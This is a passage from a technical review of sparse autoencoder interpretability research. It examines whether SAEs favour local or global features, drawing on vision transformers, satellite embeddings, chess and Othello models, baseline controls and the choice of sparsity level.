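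Most patch tokens are ordinary, so a majority of local latents doesn't by itself show that the SAE favours local features. Outlier tokens make up about 2% of patches in DINOv2, another widely used vision transformer. If they are similarly rare in CLIP, the 15% to 32% of latents that respond mainly to them are a large share of the dictionary. There may also be many local latents because the SAE has split larger concepts, the fragmentation that Mencattini and colleagues describe. Separating the SAE's effect from those of the model and the images takes further comparisons, which are in the next section and include satellite images.

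#### Removing each group

To find out what the two groups do, Ro and colleagues subtracted one group's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction from the patch vectors and trained linear probes on what was left. The tasks included labelling regions of scenes from the ADE20K dataset and classifying whole images from ImageNet. They scored the region labelling by mIoU, the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories.

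| Model | mIoU, original | Without global | Without local | ImageNet accuracy, original | Without global | Without local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 25.87 | 26.02 | 11.65 | 74.82% | 75.54% | 64.86% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 26.66 | 26.44 | 13.89 | 80.82% | 81.28% | 78.30% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 24.89 | 24.00 | 15.48 | 80.69% | 82.11% | 82.89% |

Removing the local latents cut segmentation scores roughly in half, while removing the global ones changed them by less than one point. The pattern was similar in the DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3 families of vision transformer, where removing local latents lowered scores by 10 to 19 points. This fits the idea that local latents carry the detail that segmentation needs. But in CLIP-B/16 the local group is 19 times as active as the global group on ordinary patches, so removing it takes away most of the vector in most of the image. Removing random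 latents with the same total activation would show how much of the drop comes from losing that much activation.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. Classification should benefit from image-level information, yet removing the global latents slightly raised accuracy in all three models. Ro and colleagues suggest that the remaining vectors were easier for a linear classifier to use. In the high-resolution model, removing the local latents also raised accuracy. Its global latents may be enough to classify an image, but the remaining vectors also contain everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, about 12% of the variance in that model, and the classifier could have used this too.

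### Latents that the score misplaces

The score measures how much a latent's activation changes when the context shifts slightly, which is only a proxy for how much of the image the latent uses. A latent that fires evenly on every patch of an indoor scene has the same flat map in both crops, so its score is near zero and it would count as local, even though it covers the whole image.

A position latent, which always fires at the same place in the grid, would also count as local. The one-patch offset between the crops moves its activation by one row and one column relative to the image content. That distance is $\sqrt{2}$, so in CLIP-B/16 its score is $\sqrt{2}/(13\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.08$, below the threshold of 0.14.

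The opposite mistake is possible for latents that respond to little more than a vector's length. Such a latent follows the outlier tokens as they change position, so it gets a high score even if it holds no information about the image. Outlier instability inspired the score, so it is not very surprising that high-scoring latents respond to outliers.

An untrained SAE would be a useful control here. Its activations would still grow with the length of the input vector, so some of its random latents might also score high. This is a real risk with vision dictionaries. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compares several metrics, and only the two it introduces reliably distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones.

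Choosing the threshold by eye affects the exact counts more than the overall pattern. The three thresholds correspond to average movements of about 2.6, 4.2 and 4.2 patches. Anyone comparing two dictionaries should fix the threshold beforehand or compare the full histograms.

### Where a latent fires and what makes it fire

People usually label a vision latent by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that this can be misleading. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on every layer of a CLIP-L/14 model, and some latents had their strongest activations scattered over the image, with no visible connection to any one object.

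One of these latents was most active on a patch of bare floor in a picture of a person with spilled pills. To find out why, Han and colleagues traced the activation back through the SAE's encoder and the layers of the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed to it. This produced a map of the image's patches, called the effective receptive field, which highlighted the pills. The latent fired only when spilled pills and a frowning face appeared together, so Han and colleagues labelled it "despair". Attention had moved this information to the floor patch, and someone looking only at that patch might have labelled the latent "floor".

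These maps were checked with an insertion test, which adds the original patches to a blank image in order of importance and measures how quickly the latent's activation returns. Ordering the patches by the receptive field restored the activation faster than ordering them by the latent's own activation. Even latents that fire on the object they represent showed a modest improvement.

Han and colleagues also examined the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and counted those that fired away from the evidence. Such latents were scarce before layer 9, and all the early ones fired only on the CLS token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, but this figure could easily be several percentage points off because they checked only 100 latents per layer and used a subjective criterion. It is close to Ro and colleagues' 15% for CLIP-L/14, but the two studies used different SAEs and definitions.

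Labelling latents by their top patches therefore makes a dictionary look more local than it is. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026), which challenges the standard view of outlier tokens, has the same problem. Varma and colleagues trained an SAE only on the longest 2.37% of patch vectors at layer 8 of DINOv2-small, then used a vision-language model to caption the nine patches that activated each latent most. The captions mostly described texture and background, so they concluded that outlier tokens store this kind of information instead of high-level concepts.

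However, outlier tokens sit mainly in plain background, so captions of those patches would describe texture regardless of what the tokens contained. Projecting the activations into CLIP's space gave a similar grouping, which provides some independent support. But earlier work found outliers mainly in the largest DINOv2 models, so the longest 2.37% of tokens in the small model may come from fairly ordinary patches. Tracing the latents back to their evidence, as Han and colleagues did, would be a better test.

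### High-norm patches in the reconstruction loss

The extra weight that squared error gives to long vectors can be large. If the SAE makes the same relative error on two vectors, and one is five times as long as the other, its squared error is 25 times as large. Suppose 2% of patches are outliers of this kind. They then contribute

$$\frac{0.02 \times 25}{0.02 \times 25 + 0.98 \times 1} \approx 34\%$$

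of the total loss. By the energy argument, features on outlier tokens should get latents earlier than their frequency alone would suggest. This would help global-scope features in CLIP, but it is an inference from the loss, and the available evidence tests it only indirectly.

Ro and colleagues found that their SAE for CLIP-B/16 left 2.1% of the variance unexplained on outlier tokens, compared with 9.9% over all tokens. For DINOv2-base, the figures were 0.1% and 3.9%. Extra weight on outlier tokens in the loss would produce this pattern, but it would also arise if those tokens closely resembled one another, since a few latents could then reconstruct them all. Consistent with the second explanation, the SAEs used fewer latents on outlier tokens, 13 instead of 30 in CLIP-B/16 and 7 instead of 29 in DINOv2-base.

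A single direction can account for most of the variance these tokens add. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the direction of greatest variation held 96.2% of the variance in the patch vectors at one of DINOv2-base's middle layers. The paper's SAEs left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but they left 34.3% unexplained in the 3.8% of variance outside that direction. Adding registers reduced the direction's share to about 4% and nearly closed the gap between the two unexplained percentages. A good overall reconstruction score can therefore hide poor reconstruction of nearly everything else in the image.

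Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. If that direction had been crowding out other features, the SAE should have reconstructed the rest much better without it. But the unexplained share fell only from 34.3% to 33.3%, while removing a random direction left it at 34.4%. So in this model the dominant direction seems to distort the reported score much more than it distorts the SAE's reconstruction of everything else. But they didn't record which features gained or lost a latent, so the experiment doesn't show whether outlier tokens take latents from local features.

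Long vectors can also have an advantage in the encoder, because a latent's activation before selection grows with the length of the vector and BatchTopK keeps the largest values in the batch. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) studied this effect in language models by replacing the usual encoder score with one that depends mostly on the vector's direction. In Qwen3-8B, the average accuracy of classifiers that read only the best latent for a concept rose from 66.7% to about 81%, with equally good reconstruction. Reweighting the loss so that long and short vectors had equal influence on training barely helped, so in their case the ranking of activations mattered much more than squared error. Vision SAEs may differ, since outlier tokens in Ro and colleagues' SAEs used fewer latents than average.

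#### What normalising would change

Some kinds of normalisation leave the imbalance in place. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes dividing all vectors by one fixed number. This makes training settings easier to transfer between layers, but an outlier five times as long as its neighbours stays five times as long.

Scaling every vector to length 1, as Gao and colleagues do, removes the difference in length. In the example above, the outliers' share of the loss would fall from 34% to 2% if relative errors stayed the same. The encoder would no longer rank an activation higher just because the vector is long. Fewer latents should then go to outlier tokens and more to local detail.

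The disadvantage of normalising is that the SAE no longer receives the vector's length, which has to be stored separately if the reconstruction is to go back into the model. Normalising also shrinks any local content in an outlier token. Suppose a patch has local content of length 10 and a perpendicular outlier component of length 100. After scaling to unit length, the local content has length about 0.1, compared with 1 on a patch that has only the local content. A latent for that content would probably not activate on the outlier token.

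Another option is to discard very long vectors before training. In SAEs for the Qwen language models, Delisle and Tan found that leaving out about 0.8% of the vectors brought the overall reconstruction score close to the score outside the dominant direction. But in a vision model, the discarded tokens may hold image-level information, in which case the SAE would have no examples to learn it from.

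A direct test would train two otherwise identical SAEs on the same vision model, one on the original vectors and one on the same vectors scaled to length 1. If squared error gives outliers extra latents, the second dictionary should have fewer latents that respond mainly to them. Length affects both the loss and the encoder's ranking, so separating the two effects would require a third SAE with only the loss reweighted.

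### Separate dictionaries for CLS and patches

Ro and colleagues trained only on patch tokens, so their counts leave out anything stored only in the CLS token. Adding CLS tokens to the training data would give them little weight, because each image has only one. CLIP-B/32, which uses large patches, has 49 patch tokens per image, so a feature that appears only on the CLS token of one image in a hundred would appear on 0.02% of all tokens. In CLIP-L/14-336px, which has 576 patches, the same feature would appear on under 0.002% of tokens. If the feature instead appeared on every patch of those images, it would appear on about 1% of tokens in both models.

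Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for studying vision models, avoided this problem by training separate SAEs on the two kinds of token in CLIP-B/32. Each dictionary had 49,152 latents. They compared the share of latents that were still alive after training:

| Layer | CLS only, L1 penalty | CLS only, TopK with $k = 64$ | Patches only, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
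| 1 | 3% | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 16% | 7% | 100% |
| 7 | 52% | 66% | 100% |
| 9 | 94% | 99% | 85% |
| 11 (last) | 100% | 98% | 56% |

The CLS dictionaries used few latents early on and nearly all of them in the last layers. This makes sense because the CLS token begins as the same vector in every image, so an SAE has little to distinguish in the early layers. Joseph and colleagues suggest that information moves from the patches to the CLS token as it passes through the network.

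The evidence for the CLS half of this account is good, since the trend also appears with TopK, where every token has the same number of active latents. The decline for patches is less certain, because only 45% of latents were alive in layer 1, long before the supposed transfer, and all were alive in layer 10, where the L1 penalty was far stronger than in the neighbouring layers.

A single SAE trained on all tokens gives a more direct comparison. With the same L1 setting, the CLS token activated about 78 latents in layer 3 and 1,189 in layer 11, while the average over all tokens fell from 2,054 to 1,405. All but the first of these counts exceed the vectors' 768 dimensions, so there is little reason to expect each latent to match one feature. The counts show where the variation between images is, but they are weak evidence about whether an SAE favours global features.

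The choice of layer can therefore change a test's result as much as the choice of SAE. A dictionary trained on an early layer may lack image-level latents because the model has not yet assembled image-level information. A dictionary trained only on patches from a late layer may lack them because that information is in the CLS token.

### Position in 3D shapes

The clearest case of a dictionary filled with position latents comes from 3D data. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied Dora-VAE, a model that compresses and rebuilds 3D shapes. It represents each shape as a set of vectors, one for each sampled point. They encoded 53,000 objects as 4,096 vectors each and trained a BatchTopK SAE with 512 latents and $k = 8$.

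When Miao and colleagues coloured each point by a latent's activation, most latents appeared as stripes along one axis. Each was active only within certain bands, across very different objects. One latent, for instance, fired mainly at the positive end of the vertical axis. When they removed its contribution from the vectors, parts of the rebuilt shape vanished and reappeared elsewhere. In another test, they replaced one latent's direction with that of a latent for a different band on the same axis, and the affected parts moved to the new band and kept their form. The model therefore uses these directions to place parts of a shape, and the directions are not just a by-product of neighbouring points having similar vectors.

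Training on reconstruction loss could plausibly lead the SAE to learn position, because every point has one and the model can't rebuild a shape without it. But each positional latent is far less frequent than position itself, as in GPT-2 small. An average latent in this SAE fires on only 8 in 512 vectors, or 1.6%.

Miao and colleagues conclude that Dora-VAE itself stores position as a set of separate states. They gradually removed latents in 848,000 trials and found that the error in the rebuilt shape tended to jump instead of rising steadily. The SAE could also be responsible for the stripes, since sparse autoencoders can divide a continuous quantity into ranges, as they do with circles and years. The sudden jumps don't rule this out, because subtracting part of one latent's direction may push a vector away from any position the model normally encodes.

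These results don't show how common position latents are in ordinary image models, where a patch vector has to represent many things besides position. The variance test for positional latents in text also works here, with grid positions in place of token positions. However, photographs tend to have sky at the top and their subject in the middle, so a sky latent's activation would also vary with grid position. Shifting the image by several patches distinguishes the two kinds of latent, because a sky latent's activation moves with the sky while a position latent's stays at the same place in the grid.

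## Telling the autoencoder's bias from the model's and the data's

If the tests in the last two sections show that most of a dictionary's latents are widespread, SAE training may have favoured them, the network may have few local features at that layer, or the data may consist of long texts on a single subject. One can tell these explanations apart by changing the SAE, the network or the data while keeping the other two the same.

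### Three controls and their limits

| Control | What changes | If the pattern remains |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-decoder baseline | the SAE's decoder directions are random and fixed | it doesn't depend on learned directions |
| Random-weight network | the network has learned nothing | it doesn't depend on what the network learned |
| Different or rearranged data | how often and where features occur | it doesn't depend on those properties of the data |

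An SAE with a frozen decoder has the same sparsity limit as an ordinary one, and its encoder is still trained to minimise reconstruction loss. Freezing the decoder therefore removes only the loss's influence on the dictionary. If a pattern disappears when the decoder is frozen, learning the dictionary produced it. This doesn't prove that the autoencoder is biased, because the learned directions may match what the network represents.

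An untrained transformer's vectors still depend on each token's identity and position, so an SAE could learn latents for common words from them. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) cites earlier work in which SAEs on random-weight transformers scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones. A latent that appears in both the random-weight and the trained network may still represent something the trained network uses.

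Changing the SAE's training data doesn't change what the network learned from its own training data. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the influence of the SAE's data from that of the network's data for Claude 3 Sonnet. Doing so would require a second network trained on different data.

### Frozen decoders in language models

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. They compared these with three restricted versions:

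- **Frozen decoder.** Every decoder direction keeps its random starting value.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The probing test picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measures how accurately it classifies them. Chance is 0.5. The editing test transfers latent values between prompts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan. Its score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the scores were:

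| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe 200 latents from each SAE, then tested whether another model could use each description to predict which texts activate the latent. The accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

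Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The frozen decoder comes close to trained SAEs on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder matches them on editing. The frozen decoder scores 0.55 on editing, which is poor because an edit with no effect would score about 0.5 by leaving all the other facts intact.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can reach a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given feature's direction is practically zero. But a latent that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Every latent could therefore move a long way towards a real feature. Even small movements evidently achieve a lot, since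 tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. They were significantly better at probing in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, which is too few to show that the remaining scores are equal.

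None of these tests measures frequency or extent, but they show that a readable latent is weak evidence that the SAE has found one of the network's own features. We therefore can't conclude much from a dictionary full of latents with clear local or global meanings without comparing it to a baseline.

How the random directions are drawn also matters when testing for bias. Korznikov and colleagues drew some uniformly and others to match the spread of real activations. With BatchTopK, matching raised the frozen decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57. Matched directions are already more likely to point where the activations vary most, so uniform ones are the better baseline for testing whether the loss favours high-energy features.

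### Spatial scale in satellite embeddings

Benson and colleagues make the most direct comparison of extent between trained and frozen dictionaries. AlphaEarth, a Google model, summarises a year of satellite images as a vector of 64 numbers for each 10-metre pixel. Benson and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,024 latents and an L0 of 16 on 100,000 squares of land, each 640 metres wide, and tested them on another 100,000.

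To measure the scale of latent $j$, they compared its activation at pairs of pixels $s$ and $s'$ a distance $h$ apart. With $P_h$ as the set of such pairs, the semivariance is

$$\gamma_j(h) = \frac{1}{2|P_h|}\sum_{(s,s')\in P_h}\big(z_j(s)-z_j(s')\big)^2$$

They divided this by the latent's overall variance. For a smooth map, the resulting ratio is low between nearby pixels and approaches 1 once pixels are too far apart to be related. The correlation length is the shortest distance at which the ratio reaches 0.63. They also reported how much of the variance appears between pixels less than 640 metres apart.

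This closely resembles the measure of extent for text. For a latent of frequency $p$ that has the same size whenever it is active, the normalised semivariance is

$$\frac{1-E_j(h)}{1-p}$$

where $E_j(h)$ is the probability that the latent is also active at distance $h$ from a pixel where it is active. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of pixels, and on 80% of those 100 metres from an active one. Its normalised semivariance at 100 metres is 0.20/0.99, or about 0.2. The correlation length of such a rare latent is roughly the distance at which $E_j(h)$ drops to 37%.

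In the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the median latent had 23% to 32% of its variance within 640 metres, compared with 9% for the raw dimensions the SAEs encode. The latents were therefore more local than the raw dimensions. Tessera, a second model, showed the same pattern. Benson and colleagues also tested three standard decompositions, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance.

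| Representation | Median correlation length, AlphaEarth | Variance within 640 m, Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dimensions | 1,240 km | 21% |
| Standard decompositions | 200–270 km | 34–39% |
| Trained SAEs | 20–33 km | 39–49% |
| Frozen-decoder SAE | 23 km | 46% |

The frozen-decoder SAE has almost the same spatial scale as the trained SAEs, so the learned directions can't explain the shift. Benson and colleagues attribute it to sparsity. This makes sense for a quantity that changes gradually from the equator to the poles, because a raw dimension can follow it across the whole globe, while a latent that is zero on most pixels can cover only part of its range.

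Learning the dictionary mainly improved reconstruction. On AlphaEarth, the frozen-decoder SAE left 22% of the variance unexplained, while the BatchTopK SAE, which learned its dictionary, left 2.7%. The learned latents did not have much longer correlation lengths, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that better reconstruction generally makes latents more global.

The experiment doesn't completely separate sparsity from the loss, because the frozen-decoder SAE's encoder was still trained to reconstruct. Using a random encoder as well would separate them. Benson and colleagues used such an SAE in a different test, which counted how many of 159 land classes, such as cropland or roads, matched at least one latent. The count was 120 for this SAE, 129 for the frozen-decoder SAE and 140 for the trained BatchTopK SAE.

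The comparison with raw dimensions also doesn't show that SAEs prefer local features to global ones. Each raw dimension mixes many features, and the large-scale ones account for most of its variance. A method that separated the features without favouring either kind would also produce finer maps than the raw dimensions do.

An SAE's latents can look more local simply because the network's vectors are more local. AlphaEarth's vector for a pixel also draws on the surrounding pixels, while Tessera processes each pixel alone. On the same squares of land, the raw dimensions had 9% of their variance within 640 metres in AlphaEarth and 21% in Tessera. The SAEs' shares were also higher for Tessera.

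#### The latents with the most energy

The latents that contribute most to the reconstruction tend instead to align partly with the largest principal components. In the Matryoshka SAE for AlphaEarth, six of the 1,024 latents carried 40% of the energy. For five of the six largest principal components, the latent with the closest direction was one of these six, with cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.79. The closest of 1,024 random directions would typically reach about 0.41.

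These components vary mostly between regions, so the latents that follow them mainly show where in the world a pixel is. Benson and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction loss causes this, because 91% of AlphaEarth's variance lies between the 640-metre squares; this is the energy argument applied to place. Random directions align with the components much less closely, which is evidence that learning the dictionary contributes to the alignment.

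But a Matryoshka SAE has an extra loss term that requires its first 205 latents to reconstruct the vector on their own, which encourages broad latents. The comparison would be stronger with a plain BatchTopK SAE. The largest latents of the SAE with the frozen decoder might also be regional, since its encoder has the same variance to explain.

Even these latents are less global than the components they follow. An activation can't be negative, so each latent covers only one end of a component, such as the boreal forests. A concept found on several continents may therefore have a separate latent for each region. So a dictionary needs two summaries of extent, one that counts every latent equally and one that weights each by its energy.

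#### Why specific latents need a baseline too

The frozen decoder is just as useful for testing claims about generality. Benson and colleagues sorted their land classes into 20 groups, such as forest and water, and counted how many each latent could detect. Raw AlphaEarth dimensions detected a median of 12 groups, while 88% of the Matryoshka latents and 89% of the latents with a frozen decoder detected at most one. The 88% alone is therefore not good evidence that the Matryoshka autoencoder learned to prefer specific concepts.

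The score was AUROC, the probability that a latent is more active on a random pixel of the class than on a random pixel outside it. To count as a match, a latent needed a score of at least 0.65. A latent that is zero on most pixels can reach this only if it is active on at least 30% of the class's pixels, or of the pixels outside it. The average latent was active on 1.6% of all pixels. Most sparse latents therefore matched no group (80% of the Matryoshka ones), whether or not they represented anything specific.

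### Known answers in board games

A controlled test of bias requires a list of what the network represents. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) comes close to providing one for two small language models that predict moves in chess and Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, but linear probes can recover almost the entire board from their activations.

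Karvonen and colleagues listed every combination of piece and square, 768 for chess and 128 for Othello. They then scored SAEs in two ways. For coverage, they found the latent that best detects each property, such as "a white knight is on f3", and averaged the F1 scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{i,t}F_1(i,t;g)$$

Here $G$ is the set of properties, and latent $i$ counts as active when it exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum.

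In board reconstruction, several latents can together identify a property. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find the latents that, when active, correctly indicate a property at least 95% of the time. In another 1,000 games, they predicted a piece wherever any of its latents was active, and computed the F1 score for the whole board.

Suppose a white knight is on f3 in 1,000 positions, and ten latents each detect a different 90 of them with no false positives. The best single latent has an F1 score of 0.17, while all ten together reach 0.95. A dictionary of narrow latents like these would have low coverage and high board reconstruction.

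| Game and measure | Linear probe | SAE, trained network | SAE, random-weight network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

These are the best scores from more than 500 SAEs per game, some trained with p-annealing, a sparsity schedule that the next section explains. The SAEs captured most of the board but seldom had a latent for a single square. This fits a preference for specific combinations over general features, though the network itself may represent combinations. The random-weight control shows that the SAEs did not get the board from the structure of the move lists alone.

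The coverage score inherently depends on how frequent a property is. A latent that is always active has an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$ for a property of frequency $p$, which is 0.4 for a property present in 25% of positions and 0.08 for one present in 4%. This may be why random-weight networks score higher in Othello, where any given square often holds a disc of a given colour, than in chess, where most combinations are rare. Plotting F1 against frequency could therefore suggest a bias towards frequent features in a dictionary that has none. Subtracting each property's score in the random-weight network would reduce this problem.

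Position in the sequence can also inflate the scores. Early in a chess game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so the number of moves played predicts much of the board. An SAE on the first layer, where probes find very little board information, reconstructs the board with an F1 score of 0.52 if pieces on their starting squares are counted and 0.01 if they are excluded.

Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on both measures than those with 4,096, even though the two widths looked equally good on standard measures of sparsity and model performance. The standard measures therefore did not reflect a real difference in what the dictionaries contained.

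### The missing squares in Othello

The best-known result of an earlier Othello experiment is that an SAE found only 9 of 180 board features. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the current player's disc or hold the opponent's, which gives 192 features. Linear probes detected 180 of these with an AUROC above 0.9, missing only the 12 for the four central squares. In an L1 SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 6, latents reached this level for only nine features, all of them for whether a square was empty.

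The later count of 33 uses the same 180 features and threshold. It comes from repeating the experiment on earlier layers, with separate encoder and decoder weights instead of shared ones. The separate weights made only a small difference, so the change of layer seems to explain most of the increase. The corrected count is still only 18% of the features the probes could read.

The missing features followed a pattern. Ten SAEs with different random seeds repeatedly found features near the centre and in the corners. Squares next to the centre are playable from the start, so they are occupied for more of the game. But these features are also easier to compute, because whether a square is empty depends only on whether anyone has played there, and a disc in a corner can never change colour. Frequency alone therefore can't explain the pattern.

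One explanation is that the L1 penalty favours local codes, with latents for combinations of squares instead of single squares. One Othello latent was active when a line of five particular squares were all white. If this explanation is right, several latents together could identify a square that none identifies alone, and Karvonen and colleagues' board reconstruction score of 0.95 supports this. However, they used a better Othello model and wider SAEs, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

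The sparsity method affects how many features an SAE finds. On layer 3 of the same model as in the first experiment, SAEs found 1 feature without a sparsity penalty, 29 with an L1 penalty and 34 with TopK. A version of TopK that kept the other activations in weakened form found 45. The search for good settings was informal, but a range this wide means that the low count isn't entirely due to the network.

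The network could still account for part of the result. Its task is to predict legal moves, so its later layers may represent "this move is legal" more strongly than the contents of individual squares. That would explain why SAEs found more squares in earlier layers. But probe accuracy rises with depth, so the later layers still contain information about the squares, even if other features are stronger there. The original model was also weak, with a 5% error rate on legal moves compared with 0.01% for the standard Othello model. But a separate group obtained very similar results on the standard model, so poor training is an unlikely explanation.

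A third possible explanation is the data. Othello moves flip whole lines of discs, so long runs of one colour are common, and an SAE is sparser if it represents a run with one latent instead of one per disc. If this is the main cause, changing the SAE's training method should help little, but training it on positions chosen to have fewer runs should produce more single-square latents, even with the same network and loss.

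## Setting the sparsity level and its schedule

Researchers who want a different mix of latents can choose a different L0 or tighten the sparsity limit gradually during training, without changing the data or the architecture.

### When L0 is too low

Most SAE papers treat L0 as a free choice, with lower values giving a simpler code but a worse reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the correct L0 is the average number of features that are really active, and that an SAE with any other L0 learns wrong directions.

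Their smallest test used five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One of them, feature 0, tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on some of feature 0's direction. When feature 0 instead tended not to occur with the others, their latents took on a negative amount of its direction. Because training started at the correct solution, the loss must have pulled the latents away from it.

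Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a form of feature hedging, although here every feature has a latent and the shortage is of active latents per input. A small example shows why blending pays. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and have size 1, each has its own latent, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. A alone, B alone and both together are equally common. The best blended dictionary of this kind keeps A's latent as it is and tilts B's latent towards A, with 0.62 parts of A to one part of B:

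| Input | Squared error, correct dictionary | Squared error, blended dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.276 |
| Both | 1 | 0.106 |
| Total | 1 | 0.382 |

When both features are present, a slight tilt lowers the error in proportion to its angle. When only B is present, the tilt raises the error in proportion to the angle squared, which is smaller for small angles, so some blending always lowers the loss.

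The same thing happened in a larger test with 50 features, whose frequencies ranged from 34.5% down to 5%. About 11 were active at a time. At an L0 of 5, the mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained SAE and 4.88 for the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 1 or 2, trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary, even though their latents did not closely resemble the true features. Researchers usually compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction against L0, and at low L0 the wrong dictionary would look better on such a plot.

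With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and those for the most frequent features were affected most. A tight limit therefore doesn't simply benefit frequent features, since their latents can be the least accurate in the dictionary. Widespread features may have a similar problem, because a topic that runs through a document occurs together with all of its vocabulary, much as feature 0 occurred with the other four. If L0 is too low, part of the topic's direction could end up in the latents for those words. This remains a prediction, because the artificial data had no texts or word order.

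### When L0 is too high

With an L0 of 18, the SAE in the larger test also mixed features, but many of its latents stayed correct. It had about seven more active latents per input than it needed, so it could reconstruct the same vector in many ways, and using a single latent per feature did not lower the loss.

To find the right value, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look at how strongly latents overlap with vectors in general. A latent that points along one feature should be nearly perpendicular to most activation vectors, because most of them don't contain that feature. A blended latent overlaps with many more. The procedure is:

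1. Take a batch of $b$ activation vectors, subtract the decoder's constant offset, and compute the dot product of each vector with every decoder direction.
2. Put all the products in one list, largest first.
3. Read off the value at place $n \times b$, where $n$ is well above any plausible L0. In language models, about half the dictionary's width worked best.
4. Repeat this for SAEs trained with different L0 and look for the lowest value.

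On the artificial data, the value was lowest at the true L0 of 11. A simpler measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, was lowest there too.

In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the value rose steeply once L0 fell below roughly 200. Classifiers restricted to a few latents also had their best average performance across more than 100 tasks at an L0 of around 200. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

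The classifiers provide a useful independent check, but the right sparsity level is less clear than on artificial data. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve bends near 200 but reaches its minimum elsewhere. Real dictionaries also have fewer latents than the network has features, so the number of active features that have a latent depends on the dictionary's width. If 200 is right for one dictionary, it may be wrong for a wider one.

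One L0 may not suit all latents. At layer 12, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the limit was too loose for some latents and too tight for others. This fits their finding that JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs on the classification tasks at high L0. They did not check whether the latents that needed a tighter limit were the frequent or the rare ones.

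### Sparsity and stroke length

The most direct evidence that L0 affects extent comes from a much older kind of autoencoder. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with 1,000 units on the pixels of handwritten digits. The units learned very local features at $k = 100$, longer strokes at $k = 40$, and shapes so global at $k = 10$ that they no longer divided a digit into parts. A simple classifier trained on the features had its lowest error rate, 1.35%, at $k = 25$, compared with 1.54% at $k = 40$ and 2.10% at $k = 10$.

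Makhzani and Frey judged the features by eye, but their observation makes sense because each unit must cover more of a digit when fewer units have to reproduce it.

This doesn't carry over directly to SAEs on transformers, which encode each token or patch separately. Lowering $k$ there pushes each latent to account for more of a single token's vector, not to cover more tokens. This favours narrow combinations such as "the" in physics text. The same pressure could therefore produce more global features in an autoencoder for whole images and more local ones in an SAE for text.

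### Lowering k during training

Makhzani and Frey also found a problem with starting at a low $k$. In the first passes through the data, the autoencoder assigned individual units to groups of similar images, much as k-means clustering assigns each data point to one cluster. The same units then kept being selected and improving, while the others never became active and so never learned. To reach a target of $k = 15$, Makhzani and Frey started at 100, lowered $k$ steadily over the first half of training and kept it at 15 for the second half. They report that this trains all the units, but they do not compare it with a fixed $k$.

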